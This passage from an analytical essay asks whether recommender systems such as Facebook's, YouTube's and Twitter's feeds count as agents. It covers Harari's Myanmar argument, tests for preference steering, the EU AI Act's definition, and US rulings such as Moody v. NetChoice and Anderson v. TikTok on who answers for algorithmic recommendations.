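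That would not show whether the long-term policy favoured certain videos because they changed people's tastes. To test this, researchers could find pairs of videos that people are equally likely to click on now but that the long-term policy scores very differently. They could show each person one video from a pair at random, then later compare people's tastes on a common feed. If the high-scoring videos changed people's tastes more, and in ways that led to more viewing, that would be strong evidence of steering. It would be evidence against steering if those videos were mostly first episodes of series and viewers' tastes stayed the same.

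Some newer designs allow a more direct test. The music recommender in *Session-Level Optimization* can use a model of the listener to simulate responses to the next several tracks, then play the track with the highest predicted total. Researchers could rerun the simulation with the listener's reactions held fixed, so that one track no longer affected the response to the next, and see whether the recommender picked a different track. This would come close to comparing π with π′. Holding the reactions fixed would also remove harmless effects, such as boredom with a repeated song, so researchers would need to check which kind of effect had changed the choice.

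Any of this would require access to the reward, the horizon, saved versions of the policy and the probability with which the system showed each item. Even a platform's own staff may not have those probabilities. Chen and colleagues couldn't record them at YouTube because they didn't control every recommender that supplied videos, so they trained a second model to estimate the probabilities. Outside researchers can set up test accounts and record what a feed shows them, but they can't use automated accounts to measure changes in users' tastes, because those accounts have none.

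## When the algorithmic age began and who answers for it

A recommender can shape public life without changing anyone's tastes, by selecting which posts people see. This influence is usually what people mean by an "algorithmic age", and it began before language models arrived. It doesn't show that the software was an agent. PageRank, for example, ranked web pages for everyone who used Google but failed most of the tests of agency.

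### The phrase and its date

The phrase "Algorithm Age" is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. It appears in the title of a 2017 report by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, *Code-Dependent: Pros and Cons of the Algorithm Age* (Rainie and Anderson, 2017). Rainie and Anderson didn't claim to have coined it. "Some are calling this the Age of Algorithms", according to the Benton Institute's summary of the report.

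Elon University's *Code-Dependent* reports a survey that asked 1,302 technologists, scholars and others whether "the coming age of algorithms" would be good for society. About a third expected more good than harm, another third expected more harm than good, and the rest thought it would be about even. The same project described the age as both present and still to come, so the phrase is a poor guide to when it began.

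The phrase also implied very little about agency. Elon University explained algorithms as "digital codes used to accomplish a wide variety of tasks", a definition broad enough to include a payroll program. Futurism's *AI* used "our algorithmic age" for a world of search engines, e-mail and satellite navigation, and described AI as its next stage.

Early collaborative filters are one possible starting point. Ringo had only a couple of thousand users in its first months, but its commercial successor, Firefly, opened in January 1996 and, according to Schrage's *History's Great Recommenders*, peaked at 3 million user profiles when America Online had barely 4.5 million users. Barnes & Noble made a deal with Firefly for book recommendations, and a nervous Amazon made a similar deal with a rival start-up. Schrage worked alongside Maes's group and thinks it deserves more credit, so he may be overstating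 Firefly's reach, and one person can create several profiles. Even so, recommenders were evidently familiar to a good part of the small online public.

People could use the web without Firefly, though. Search is a stronger candidate for the start of the algorithmic age, because someone looking into an unfamiliar subject had little choice but to accept a program's ordering of the pages. Keyword search engines already ranked pages before Google, so PageRank, published in 1998, improved an existing practice.

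Unlike a search engine, which responds to a query, a ranked feed selects things that nobody asked for. If the algorithmic age means that software determines what a public pays attention to, feeds are the best starting point, and the date varies by country. The change was sudden in Myanmar, where Schissler reports that the price of a SIM card fell from nearly $1,000 to just over $1 by early 2014, and that more than 80% of the population owned a mobile phone in 2016. Estimates of the share of phone owners who actively used Facebook range from 35% to 85%. Together, these figures imply that 28% to 68% of the population used it. Even the lower figure is a large audience for one company's feed, and most of these people used no other social platform.

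The date of the first software agent depends on the definition of "agent". If a thermostat is an agent, as Franklin and Graesser accepted, then agents are older than the web. LinUCB, described in 2010, is the earliest of the five systems that clearly passes the causal test, and the YouTube recommender described in 2018 is the earliest that clearly meets Butlin's criterion. Engineers who reserve "agentic" for systems that plan and choose their own tools would say that agents began with language models. The 2010 and 2018 dates are those of papers about particular systems, and earlier software may have met the same tests.

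### Facebook's feed in Myanmar

The historian Harari makes the best-known argument that an older feed acted as an agent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), he says AI differs from every earlier technology because it starts to make decisions itself, whereas the inventor of a printing press still decides what to print. He counts the feeds of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter as primitive, first-generation examples. In his account, the companies gave the software the task of increasing engagement, and it found, without being told to do so, that the easiest way was to spread hate, fear and greed.

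In *Nexus* he applies this to Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army unlawfully killed thousands of Rohingya, a persecuted and mostly Muslim minority, and displaced more than 700,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment. UN investigators later concluded that the army's operations warranted prosecution for genocide. Facebook acknowledged that it hadn't done enough to keep people from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence".

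Harari thinks this admission is inadequate. In a passage reprinted in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, he objects that, in this account, users are to blame for the hatred and Facebook is to blame only for failing to stop them. The account leaves out that the company's own software repeatedly recommended the posts of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, to hundreds of thousands of people. Harari contrasts Wirathu with Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered more than 800 Muslims and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. He writes that in the contest for attention between such people, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". Because the algorithms could have recommended cooking classes or sermons on compassion instead, he compares them to newspaper editors rather than printing presses.

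The comparison is right that a press prints whatever someone puts in it, while the feed selected posts without anyone approving each choice. But PageRank did the same with web pages, so selecting without supervision isn't enough to separate an agent from a tool.

Harari's two further reasons are that the results surprised the people who built the feed and that AI "learns and changes by itself". Surprise is weak evidence, since a bridge can collapse in a way its engineers never imagined. Learning is better evidence. Suppose people in Myanmar had stopped reacting to hateful posts. If Facebook's feed worked like Twitter's, its models would have learned this from new records, and the next version would have ranked those posts lower. By the causal test, the feed together with its learning process would then have been an agent that pursued reactions rather than hatred, since it would have promoted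 hatred only while hatred got reactions.

For the same reason, the algorithms "could have chosen" compassion only in a limited sense. A feed of this kind would have recommended sermons if more people had reacted to them, or if Facebook had changed what it counted. But it could not have decided that compassion mattered more than engagement, whereas an editor can decide this and resign if the owner forbids it.

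### Influence without agency

The obvious reply to Harari is that something can have enormous influence without being an agent. Low SIM card prices helped bring most of Myanmar online within a few years, but a price isn't an agent. A radio transmitter can carry calls for violence to a whole country without selecting anything. An agent can also have little influence. LinUCB pursued clicks very effectively, but its task was to pick the story for one panel on a news page.

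Many human agents were also involved in Myanmar. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the disinformation and the calls for the elimination of the Rohingya to users associated with the army and with radical Buddhist nationalist groups. People who follow a page see its posts even in a feed sorted by newest first, so some of this material would have spread without any ranking by predicted reactions.

In *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV*, Kissane puts much of the blame on the recommendation algorithms, but she also blames hopelessly inadequate moderation, payments that rewarded popular content, and a large covert influence operation that Facebook's owner, Meta, allowed to continue. She writes that the algorithms and the payments turned "thousands of carefully laid sparks into flamethrowers". If she is right, people started the trouble and the ranking made it much worse.

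UN investigators called Facebook's role in the genocide of the Rohingya "significant" and even "determining". Schissler accepts that this view has a basis but finds the usual explanation too narrow, because it focuses almost exclusively on posts that demeaned the Rohingya. Findings about Facebook's overall role don't isolate the effect of ranking, because the platform also gave people pages, groups and a way to share posts, and it had almost no competitors.

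To measure the ranking's influence, researchers would have to compare how far the same posts spread in a ranked feed and in a chronological one. A large difference would not show whether the feed was an agent. To find that out, they would have to compare what the feed promoted with what it would have promoted if people had reacted differently.

Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, argues that people's beliefs are less malleable than Harari supposes and that conspiracy theories mostly appeal to people already inclined to believe them. This may be true, but a post can do harm without changing any beliefs. It can show people who already hate a minority that their neighbours do too, which may make them more willing to act.

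One school of sociology would agree with Harari that Facebook's feed is an actor, but its definition is too broad to support his argument. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes Bruno Latour's view that anything that makes a difference is an actor, even a hammer or a rug. By that definition a printing press is an actor too, and Harari's argument depends on the difference between the press and the feed.

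### A legal definition without agents

Lawmakers can regulate recommenders without deciding whether they are agents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system without using the word "agent". The definition covers machine-based systems that run with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

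These are weaker forms of nearly the same properties philosophers use to define agents. Autonomy in the Act means some independence from human involvement, which is close to running unattended. Adaptation is optional, so a frozen model can qualify. The difference between YouTube's deployed ranker and its learning process, which decided the causal test, therefore doesn't matter here. Objectives can be implicit, so they don't have to be written in the code.

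Inference is the most demanding requirement. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only follows rules defined solely by people. Twitter's feed, LinUCB and YouTube's recommender would presumably qualify, because they learn from data how to choose. PageRank probably wouldn't, since Brin and Page specified every step of the calculation. Ringo is harder to classify because people wrote its formula, but its predictions came from the ratings it had collected.

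The Act assigns duties mainly to "providers", who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and to "deployers", who use it in their work. Both are people or organisations. Their duties depend mostly on the system's purpose, so a recommender that meets the definition isn't necessarily subject to strict rules. But a company can't avoid the definition by arguing that its software is only a tool, and it keeps its duties even if it argues that the software is an agent.

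### Whose recommendation it is

American courts have had to decide whose choice a recommendation expresses under two laws. The First Amendment protects speech, including a company's, from government interference. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over content that other people provide, but not over their own speech.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, explains that the Supreme Court's majority treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page as expressive activity by the companies. The companies exercise "editorial judgments" when they choose which posts to display and how. The majority did not discuss Section 230 or decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

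Less than two months later, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used this reasoning against a platform. Tawainna Anderson had sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" shown in videos the app had recommended. A lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, and the appeals court revived it. "TikTok makes choices about the content recommended and promoted to specific users", Judge Patty Shwartz wrote, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2024). The opinion, *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*, limits immunity to other people's speech and treats the recommendations as TikTok's own. The judges did not decide whether TikTok was liable for the death.

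Calvert thinks the court confused two areas of law. In his view, a company can have a constitutional right to arrange other people's videos without each video becoming the company's own speech. An anthology is a fair parallel, since the editor chooses the stories but doesn't become their author. But the parallel also suggests that Anderson could complain about the selection, because someone other than the videos' makers had put them in front of her daughter.

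In April 2026, in *Doe v. Meta Platforms*, two more judges, both on the Ninth Circuit, wrote separately that courts should reconsider how far Section 230 protects personalised algorithms. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a deepening conflict between that circuit's existing approach and the Third Circuit's, which the Supreme Court had so far declined to resolve. In August, the Ninth Circuit added to the pressure on platforms by ruling that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's decision to deny it immunity. Companies in that position have to continue defending the case before they can appeal. Cope (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

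Another ruling that month described feeds very differently. Meta, Google and TikTok had asked a federal court to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), he called the feeds "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", and therefore not the companies' expression. A trial judge in North Carolina had reasoned similarly about TikTok, in a decision quoted by JOLT Digest. The companies have appealed against Davila's ruling.

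Calling the software a "mirror" leaves out a great deal. Two companies could show the same viewer different pages from the same posts because one gives more weight to replies. Twitter, not the reader, chose to count a reply many times as much as a like in its feed. LinUCB sometimes showed an article because it had too little data about that article, regardless of the visitor's interests.

Davila, though, was deciding a narrower question, whether the feeds express the companies' views. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till is pursuing a goal, but it isn't stating an opinion about sweets. Similarly, a recommender can pursue watch time without expressing the company's views. So his conclusion may be right even though the metaphor is misleading.

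The metaphor could also help the companies in other cases. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reasons that a feed that only reflects what users like should be immune under Section 230, because it adds nothing of the platform's own. Davila didn't address this. The day after his ruling, a state judge in New Mexico held that Section 230 did not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features.

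Harari's comparison with newspaper editors can both help and hurt companies in court. Under *Moody*, the more a company's feed resembles an editor's work, the stronger its defence against regulation, but under *Anderson* that resemblance exposes it to lawsuits. In both cases the judges treated the company as the editor, and none of these rulings depended on whether the software was an agent.

### Who gets the blame

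Timaite and Castelle warn that the label could still shift blame in practice. They argue that people grant agency to one another, partly by holding one another to account. They reject the idea that agency is a property inside a system that researchers could measure and companies could increase.

Timaite and Castelle borrow a two-part account of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The first part is flexibility, which means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. The second is accountability, which means being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. They then checked six definitions of an agent from the 1990s, including those of Maes, Russell and Norvig, and Franklin and Graesser. All six covered controlling and designing behaviour, but only the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi, a multi-agent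 systems researcher, included any form of accountability. He thought, for example, that an agent might owe another a favour for its help.

On this view, calling a model "agentic" invites people to treat it as able to answer for its actions, which it isn't. Companies then have an incentive to encourage the label, because people may blame the model instead of its makers. Timaite and Castelle worry most about proposals to make AI agents legal persons, which could lead to "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do. They think AI agents are unlikely to become legal persons soon.

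They criticize how people now talk about language models, but people spoke of recommenders in the same way. In the *Yale Review*, Shechtman mocks the habit of treating "the Algorithm" as an agent with a mysterious power over human desires. She calls the claim that even its makers don't know how it works "a clever alibi".

The incentive is real, but there is less evidence that the label works as an excuse. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite an experiment suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Companies can also avoid blame without the label. In Pew Research Center's *Theme 7* (2017), experts complained that the people who create algorithms are not accountable to society, years before companies began to advertise "agentic" products.

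Denying that a system is an agent can also shift blame. In its statement about Myanmar, Facebook said that people had used its platform to incite violence, which treats the platform as a tool and directs attention to the users. Describing a feed as a mirror has a similar effect, because if the feed only reflects the viewer, the viewer seems responsible for what appears on the screen.

A more practical objection to denying agency is that it can hide how a system behaves. Suppose a feed predicts that 9% of readers will react to one hateful post about a minority, 8% to another and 3% to a sympathetic one. If moderators think of the feed as a passive channel, they will remove the worst post, and the other hateful post will move to the top. Someone who thinks of the feed as pursuing reactions will expect this and consider changing what it ranks posts by. Crook has a similar worry about viewers,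 who he thinks are less careful with a recommender because they don't recognise it as an agent.

Timaite and Castelle could reply that all of this can be explained without the word "agent". They could say that the feed ranks posts by predicted reactions and learns from the results, and point to the AI Act, whose legal definition includes objectives and adaptation without calling anything an agent. This reply is mostly right. The word is a convenient warning that a system will adjust to interference, but it also suggests that the system has intentions. Describing the system's objective and how it learns gives the same warning without implying intentions.

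Calling an algorithm an agent doesn't have to excuse its makers. In law, an agent is often someone who acts on behalf of a principal, and the principal can be liable for what the agent does. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who argue that the rules making one party liable for another's acts still apply to AI agents, since software has no money to pay damages. Treating Facebook's feed as this kind of agent would make it easier to hold the company responsible.

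Responsibility depends more on what people knew and could have changed than on whether the feed was an agent or a tool. Harari says that Facebook's managers neither intended nor expected to spread hatred. That is some excuse for the first months, but it gets weaker once a company has seen what its feed promotes. Kissane writes that Meta let the covert operation in Myanmar continue although it knew of similar campaigns elsewhere. If so, Meta is equally responsible for that decision in either case.
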